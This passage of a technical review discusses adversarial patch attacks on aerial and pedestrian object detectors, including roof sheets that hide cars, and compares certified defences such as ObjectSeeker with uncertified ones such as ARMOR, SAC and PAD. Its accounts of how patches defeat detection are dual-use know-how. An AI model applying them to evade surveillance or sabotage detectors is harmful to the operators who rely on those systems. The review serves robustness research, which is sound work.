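Upright boxes create a different problem when a car park lies at an angle to the image. If the cars point at 45 degrees, each needs an upright box 4.45 m square, and with 2.5 m bays neighbouring boxes overlap by 36% of their area. With 2.3 m bays the overlap is 40.3%, just above the 40% that a certificate at T = 0 requires, so a box around one car can certify its neighbour. A car the detector missed could then count towards certified recall.

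Rotated boxes that follow each car's outline avoid this overlap. The IoA proof uses only the areas of regions, so it also holds for rotated boxes as long as the merging step returns a region that contains everything it merges.

ObjectSeeker loses little average precision on clean ground-level photographs, but this is weak evidence about its loss in a full car park, where spanning boxes are much more likely. The grouping step's settings changed clean performance by only about 0.2 points in those tests, which is also weak evidence about their effect in a full car park.

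### A sheet on every roof

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who can alter every object in the scene. They divided each object's box into a grid and changed up to half of its squares, shifting each colour value by at most 10 of the 255 levels. On 2,000 images cut from DOTA, recall for a Faster R-CNN detector fell from 77.7% to 26.6%. An earlier attack on the same images lowered it to 49.8%, and their example images show the earlier attack hiding fewer objects as the scene becomes denser. The changes were digital and too faint to survive as printed sheets, but they suggest that an attacker who can reach every vehicle doesn't need strong patterns.

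A masked copy of the image protects a car only if the mask removes every patch, because the copy must exactly match the clean image under the same mask. If all five cars in the row have a patch in the middle of the roof, a single mask covering everything below the patches' top edge would leave the front ends of the cars visible. This doesn't work if there is a second row of cars or the owners put their patches in different places.

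Xiang and colleagues handled two patches by applying every pair of masks from their set, so that each mask could remove one patch. They tested this on 200 VOC images, with each patch covering 0.5% of the image. Using ten lines per axis gave 40 masks and 1,600 ordered pairs. Certified recall was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for patches on the target. Average precision on the clean images stayed at 94.4%.

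These certified recalls are 7.2, 22.1 and 12.9 points below those for a single patch with the same total area. The comparison is rough because the single-patch test used the full VOC test set and 30 lines per axis, but the second patch clearly lowers certified recall most when it can lie on or near the object.

Even the 5.1% may be too high. Two patches can occupy more than 10¹¹ combinations of positions in a 600 by 1000 pixel image, so the evaluation covered only one in 2,500. An object that passed might fail at a skipped combination, so checking every combination could only lower the figure. A full check seems feasible, because whether a mask covers a patch depends only on which lines the patch crosses or lies between. With ten lines per axis, each patch has at most 441 cases, so two patches have fewer than 200,000 combinations.

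The number of masked copies grows quickly with the number of patches and then levels off, because any combination of one-sided masks leaves a rectangle of the image visible, and four masks are enough to set its four sides. The table assumes 30 lines per axis and 19 milliseconds per detector run on one processor.

| Patches | Combinations of masks | Different copies, excluding blank ones | Time per frame |
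|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 7,260 | 4,590 | 1.5 minutes |
| 3 | 295,240 | 56,790 | 18 minutes |
| 4 | 9.1 million | 246,015 | 1.3 hours |
| 5 | 225 million | 246,015 | 1.3 hours |

Zheng and colleagues describe ObjectSeeker's computation as growing exponentially with the number of patches, but only the number of combinations grows that way. The number of copies the detector has to process does not, because many combinations leave the same rectangle visible. Even so, more than an hour per frame would be impractical for a satellite scene with over a thousand tiles.

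In a benchmark of pedestrian detectors, a second patch lowered average precision on YOLOv3 by 0.3 points for ObjectSeeker and 0.2 for DetectorGuard. The benchmark has no three-patch results for either of these certified defences. NutNet, a heuristic defence, lost 5.3 points going from one patch to three. These scores come from one known attack, so they don't contradict the much larger fall in certified recall.

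### One crop per vehicle

Since four masks leave only a rectangular window visible, the defender could also cut out a separate window for each vehicle. If no window touches more than one patch, each window reduces to the single-patch case.

In a convoy, it is fairly easy to ensure that each tile touches only one roof sheet. If the vehicles keep 20 m apart, any tile less than 20 m wide meets this condition. Tiles can then be just under 400 pixels wide at 0.05 m per pixel, but only 66 pixels wide at 0.30 m. The operator must also use a merging rule that never compares boxes from different tiles.

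Parked cars are too close together for ordinary tiles. The square crop from the classifier example is 6.4 m wide, so with 2.5 m bays it includes part of each neighbouring car's roof and could contain three sheets. A crop no more than 3.2 m wide, centred on the car and aligned with the bay, excludes the neighbours' roofs. As with masks, the operator would have to blank the neighbours before rotating or enlarging the crop.

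The requirement on the step that finds the crops is harder to meet. If a detector finds them, it processes the whole scene with all its sheets, so certifying it is the multiple-patch problem again.

A regular grid of crops avoids relying on a detector but takes a lot of computation. Crops of 64 by 64 pixels placed every 8 pixels would give 14,641 crops per 1024-pixel frame, or about 527,000 classifier runs with 36 masks each. Each car would also appear in several crops, so the operator would have to merge the results to get a count, and an attacker could interfere with the merging.

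A map of the parking bays solves both problems, because it fixes the crops in advance and each bay holds at most one car. It can also give both a lower and an upper limit on the count. Suppose a car park has 100 bays with 60 cars, and the classifier has certificates for 40 of the cars and for 30 of the 40 empty bays. The reported count must then lie between 40 and 70 whatever the sheets show, as long as no crop contains more than one sheet. ObjectSeeker can't give an upper limit, because it doesn't certify that a place is empty.

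The map has to match the image closely, because an error of 2.5 m along the row would assign every result to the next bay. If software aligns the image with the map by comparing their contents, a patch could in principle affect the alignment too, so fixed markers well away from the cars would be safer. The method also can't find vehicles outside marked bays, so it could work for car parks and harbour berths, but not for a convoy on an unknown route.

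### How many cars one patch can hide

Shrestha and colleagues credit Sun's group with observing that a single patch is less able to affect every object in an overhead image because there are so many. This is reasonable for an attacker with one patch, though Sun and colleagues measured attacks on every object, not the reach of one patch. They describe the objects as "globally sparse and locally dense", so a patch placed in a cluster could still affect many vehicles.

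The certification procedure checks each car separately for whether any allowed patch could hide it, so certified recall doesn't measure how many cars a single patch could hide at once. If none of the 500 cars in a car park can be certified, certified recall is zero, but that doesn't mean one patch could hide all 500, since the worst patch position differs from car to car.

ObjectSeeker's certification checks every object against every patch position, so researchers could count how many objects keep their guarantee at each position and report the lowest count for the image. This would give a better figure without extra detector runs.

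Under the default settings, a sheet on the roof of any 15 by 6 pixel car can defeat that car's certificate, but cars at least 33 pixels from the sheet along either axis can keep theirs. If each car takes up 20 m², including half the aisle, one sheet could remove the guarantee from about 30 cars. In a car park with 500 cars, about 470 could keep it, provided the detector finds them in the masked copies. Certified recall against on-target patches would still be 0%. The guarantees are also only for IoA, so they don't ensure a separate box for each of the 470 cars.

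### Averages dominated by a few images

Xiang and colleagues calculate certified recall by pooling all the annotated objects in the test set, so images with more objects have more weight. Suppose a test set has one harbour image with 1,000 boats, of which 5% have certificates, and 99 other images with ten vehicles each, of which 40% have certificates. The average certified recall over images is 39.7%, but the pooled figure is 22.4% because the harbour image contains about half of the objects.

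Both averages are valid. An operator who wants to know how many vehicles are protected in total needs the pooled figure, while one who monitors many separate sites may care more about the average site. One weakness of the image average is that an image with one vehicle can only score 0% or 100%, and an image with no vehicles has no score.

Zheng and colleagues measured how accurately each defence locates a patch by calculating the overlap between predicted and true patch areas, both by pooling pixels across images and by averaging over images. Four of the nine heuristic defences scored higher with pooling and the other five with averaging, depending partly on how well each defence located large patches.

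Researchers who test certificates on overhead images should therefore report both figures and give separate results for sparse and crowded images. They should also separate the results by vehicle class, since small vehicles dominate benchmarks such as DOTA.

Dense images also make the results look more certain than they are. A thousand boats in one harbour share the same light, camera angle and resolution, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand boats in different places. Shrestha and colleagues had a similar problem, because all their test views showed the same three vehicles. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the vehicles instead of the individual views, which gave wider, more realistic ranges. The equivalent for certified recall would be to resample whole scenes, keeping all the tiles from a scene together.

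## Uncertified defences on aerial images

An operator who wants to protect small vehicles today has little choice but to use an uncertified defence, because ObjectSeeker at its default settings does not certify any 15 by 6 pixel car against a roof sheet. Researchers have tested uncertified defences on overhead images, in one case with printed patches on real cars. Some of these defences need only one detector run per image, and they may work against attacks that no certificate covers. However, they guarantee no limit on the damage that a better patch could do.

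### Training on cars without their surroundings

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, changed the detector's training instead of searching images for patches. They assumed fewer than 1,000 labelled training images, because someone has to annotate images from each new site by hand. They fine-tuned a YOLOv3 detector, already trained on COWC, on 780 frames of a video of one side street and tested it on the remaining 63.

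The extra training has three phases. The first uses ordinary images. The second blackens every pixel outside the annotated boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each box. The third mixes the original images back in. The black background should stop the detector from relying on a car's surroundings, while the random patches teach it to recognise a car with something on its roof. In use, the detector takes ordinary images and runs once on each.

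Wang and colleagues mainly measured the detector's average confidence in the annotated cars, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50. The attacker optimises a transfer patch against the undefended detector, without knowing the defence, and a defence-aware patch against the newly trained detector. All the patches sit on car roofs.

| Test | Undefended | Ordinary extra training | ARMOR |
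|---|---|---|---|
| Street, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer patch | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, defence-aware patch | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone, transfer patch | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone, defence-aware patch | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street, printed transfer patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

On the street images, the rival defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against the defence-aware patch. ARMOR beat the best of them by 0.32. The rivals included PAD, which searches for patches, and SHIELD, which compresses the image. Wang and colleagues tested all the rivals by reusing the patch made against the detector with ordinary extra training, but they tested ARMOR with a patch made against ARMOR itself, so ARMOR's test was, if anything, the harder one.

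Most of the gain came from the black backgrounds. Random patches alone raised confidence against the defence-aware patch from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the black-background phase raised it to 0.59. But that phase also increased false car detections, and average precision on clean images fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Mixing the original images back in restored average precision to 1.00, with confidence at 0.62.

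The benefit looks smaller when measured by average precision. Under the defence-aware patch, average precision was 0.97 for ARMOR and 0.95 for the detector with ordinary extra training, even though the latter's average confidence had dropped to 0.14. The patched cars still scored higher than nearly everything else in the street, so an operator could have found most of them by lowering the threshold. This would be riskier in a satellite scene, where far more background objects could score above a low threshold.

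An average of 0.62 also means some cars are missed. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the cars score below 0.50.

### Stronger attacks and moving cars

Wang and colleagues then tried five variations of their defence-aware attack, which gave confidences from 0.66 down to 0.48. The lowest came from starting the patch from random colours instead of the transfer patch, and it puts the average car just below the usual threshold. They seem to have changed one element at a time, so an attack that combines the successful changes might lower confidence further.

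They also tested patches on the ground around the car, which ARMOR's training does not include. A transfer attack with these patches left ARMOR at 0.78 and the other defences at 0.21 to 0.66. They did not optimise ground patches against ARMOR, because this would have taken over 600 times as much computation as optimising a roof patch.

ARMOR reduced detection confidence on clean images with motion blur. The test used photographs of three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving fast in a small area is unsafe. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector. With a printed patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59 and the undefended detector's was 0.11. An operator who watches fast traffic would therefore get protection against patches in exchange for lower confidence on clean images.

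All of these images come from a fixed camera, a drone or the toy-car set-up, and none come from satellites. A detector that has learned to ignore a car's surroundings may struggle on satellite images at 0.30 m per pixel, where a car covers 90 pixels and the road beneath it is a useful clue.

### Finding the patch first

Other defences try to locate the patch and blank it before the detector runs. SAC, from *Segment and Complete*, uses a small network that labels each pixel as patch or not. An attacker can fool this network into marking only part of the patch, so SAC then fills in the shape. For a square patch s pixels wide, let M be the true patch area and M̂ the area that the network marks. If the two differ in at most a fraction γ of the patch's pixels,

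d(M̂, M) ≤ γ s²

then the filled-in area covers the whole patch. SAC achieves this by blanking every square that lies within the tolerance of the marked area. The guarantee is conditional, because nothing stops an attacker from pushing the network's error beyond γ.

According to *SpaNN* (2025), a paper on detecting several patches at once, Jedi maps the local entropy of the image, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are, and keeps the areas above a threshold derived from clean images. A second network then refines the shape of these areas, and Jedi fills them in.

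*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two other clues and needs no training on patches. A patch usually has little to do with its surroundings, so PAD measures how much each small window of the image reveals about its neighbours. A patch may also differ in image quality from the rest of the picture, which shows up when PAD recompresses the image. PAD combines the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values, cleans up the result and matches it to outlines from a general-purpose segmentation model. Finally, it blacks out the matched areas.

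### Twenty pixels on a roof

These clues are much weaker on a small vehicle. A patch that covers 12% of a 300 by 120 pixel pedestrian has 4,320 pixels, while a patch that covers the same share of a 15 by 6 pixel car touches at most 20.

The SAC paper tests the defence on overhead images from xView, with one square patch, 50 to 100 pixels wide, at a random place in each image. At xView's 0.3 m per pixel, that is 15 to 30 m on the ground. With the 50-pixel patch, mean average precision was 8.4% without a defence and 24.4% with SAC, even when the attacker optimised the patch against SAC too. It was 27.2% on images without a patch. So SAC can remove a patch the size of a building, but this is little evidence that it can remove one the size of a sheet of paper on a car.

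The smallest patch size in SAC's shape-filling step was 25 pixels, or 7.5 m, in those tests. Even if the network marked all 20 pixels of the roof sheet and no others, the result would differ from a 25-by-25-pixel square in 605 of 625 pixels, or 97%. The step would miss the sheet unless its tolerance was so loose that almost any stray marks would trigger it. An operator could add smaller sizes, but would also have to retrain the network on tiny patches.

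The entropy of n pixel values can't exceed log₂ n bits, so a 20-pixel patch can reach at most 4.3 bits per colour channel, while a large patch can approach 8. A larger window around the small patch would contain mostly car and tarmac, and gravel or treetops could easily have higher entropy.

PAD's clean-up step removes isolated small dots, and a roof sheet would probably appear as one on its map. Its compression clue is also weak for a printed sheet, since one camera records the sheet and the car together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality this clue relies on may fade in physical attacks. Objects cover only 1.6% of the pixels in DOTA's second version, so the fifth of the image that PAD initially keeps is about 12 times their total area.

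The measured results agree with this, although they come from photographs of people. Jing and colleagues counted a patch as located if the defence covered at least half of it. When each image had one large patch in the corner, SAC and PAD located every patch. When there were printable patches on every visible pedestrian, including small figures in the distance, SAC located 34% to 38% of them, Jedi 29% to 35% and PAD 65% to 86%. Jing and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the small patches on distant people. Zheng and colleagues also found in their pedestrian benchmark that larger patches were easier to locate, though they hurt the final detections more.

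Locating the patch may not be enough either. In an example from Wang and colleagues, PAD found and blanked one of two roof patches, but the detector still missed the car with the blanked patch.

### Scores against chosen attacks

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these defences. They optimised 94 patches with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors and applied them to 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. The table gives average precision on people, in percent. The first two result columns cover all 11 detectors. The last two use one T-SEA patch per image, the only setting that includes certified defences.

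| Defence | Mean | Worst case | T-SEA, YOLOv3 | T-SEA, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 86.6 | 84.7 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | – | – | 69.2 | 71.5 |

ObjectSeeker beat SAC and Jedi on both detectors, so a certified defence doesn't always perform worse in tests. It isn't always slower than an uncertified one either. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which would come to 72 minutes for the 144 tiles of a 10,000-pixel scene, compared with an estimated 5.5 minutes for ObjectSeeker. These timings come from different processors, but the gap is large.

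The worst cases are far below the means, so a defence's score depends heavily on which patches the testers choose. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), for example, reports that its natural-looking patches, made with an image generator, defeat SAC, possibly because SAC was trained on noise-like patches. In the benchmark, SAC did not help against one set of natural-looking patches. However, those patches were weak. An undefended detector still reached 73.5% against them, compared with 33.9% against an ordinary printed pattern.

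ObjectSeeker does much worse in Jing and colleagues' tests, which used 288 photographs of pedestrians, three detectors and 11 patches. In 20 of the 33 combinations of detector and patch, mean average precision was lower with ObjectSeeker than without any defence. With YOLOv3 and one natural-looking patch, adding ObjectSeeker lowered it from 64.9% to 29.3%.

ObjectSeeker's certificate did not cover nine of the 11 patches, because its default masks assume a single patch and the attacker put a copy on nearly every visible person. The other two were single squares in the corner of the image. Against the larger of these, Faster R-CNN's average precision was 3.8% without a defence and 4.6% with ObjectSeeker. The certificate could still hold for every person in the image, because average precision penalises the false and oversized boxes that the certificate allows.

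Wang and colleagues write that ObjectSeeker fails against multiple or large patches. They cite Jing and colleagues for this and did not test it themselves. They are right about multiple patches when ObjectSeeker uses its default masks, but a larger patch noticeably lowers certified recall only when it lies on the object.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

Certified recall and a score under attack limit the same unknown quantity from opposite sides. Call an object safe if no patch in the threat model can hide it. A certificate proves that an object is safe, but some safe objects don't get one. A tested attack shows that the objects it hides are not safe, but a better attack might hide more. So, for one defence, one threat model and one definition of a detection,

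certified recall ≤ share of safe objects ≤ recall under a tested attack

If a detector still finds 70 of 100 cars under the best attack anyone has tried, and 10 of those are certified, the number of safe cars is between 10 and 70. Better proofs can raise the lower bound, and better attacks can reduce the upper bound.

The published numbers can't be put directly into this inequality because they measure different things. ObjectSeeker's 15.5% on COCO is certified recall, counting any overlap with the object, against a patch at any position on it. Its 69.2% in the benchmark is average precision at an IoU of 0.5, against a single pattern, on images of people. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. NutNet's 87.4% compared with ObjectSeeker's 15.5% also doesn't show that NutNet is more robust, because NutNet has no lower bound above zero.

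For a 15 by 6 pixel car with a roof sheet, ObjectSeeker's default lower bound is also zero. The best argument for uncertified defences on small targets is that a certificate covering no cars gives an operator nothing to rely on, whereas tests of ARMOR at least show that ARMOR defeats certain printed sheets. Uncertified defences can also help with a sheet on every roof, strips beside the car and false detections, which ObjectSeeker's single-patch certificate does not cover.

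The case for certificates is that uncertified defences score lower once attackers adapt to them. On xView, JPEG compression raised mean average precision under a 50-pixel patch to 19.3%. When SAC's designers optimised the patch against the compression, the figure fell to 11.2%, so the defence lost about three quarters of its benefit. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retested ten such defences on a Faster R-CNN pedestrian detector, with patches optimised against each one. NAPGuard scored 47.0%, about ten points above no defence, after averaging 85.8% with the same type of detector in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Differences between the attacks may explain part of that drop. Jedi scored highest, at 64.4%, although *PBCAT*'s text names SAC as the best, at 57.1%.

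None of the ten exceeded 6% when the attacker covered a simulated person's clothing with an adversarial pattern. Patch certificates don't cover such attacks either. PBCAT's own method, which trains the detector on optimised patches and faint noise over the whole image, reached 77.6% against the patch and 60.2% and 56.4% against two clothing patterns. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on their small aerial dataset and found it highly unstable, so it may need more labelled images than one site can supply.

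SAC shows how much a defence's measured robustness can depend on who designs the attack. Its designers found that it lost little under adaptive attack, but Zheng and colleagues bypassed it easily. ARMOR is new, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from its designers, who have already found an attack that lowers its score from 0.62 to 0.48.

An operator could also combine the two approaches, since ObjectSeeker works with any detector. ObjectSeeker keeps the detector's ordinary detections, and ARMOR training would make those harder to attack. Training on mostly black images might also help the detector with ObjectSeeker's masked copies. But ARMOR's black areas never cut through a car, and its black-background phase made the detector prone to false boxes in unmasked regions, so the combination could lower precision. Wang and colleagues did not try it.

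Running a patch locator such as SAC before ObjectSeeker applies its masks can invalidate the proof. The attacker can influence which parts of the image the locator blanks, so the masked copies of the attacked and clean images may no longer match. The proof still holds if the locator runs separately on each masked copy, because it then acts as part of the detector and never receives the patch in copies where the mask covers it. This requires 121 locator runs per tile, which would take an hour at PAD's speed.
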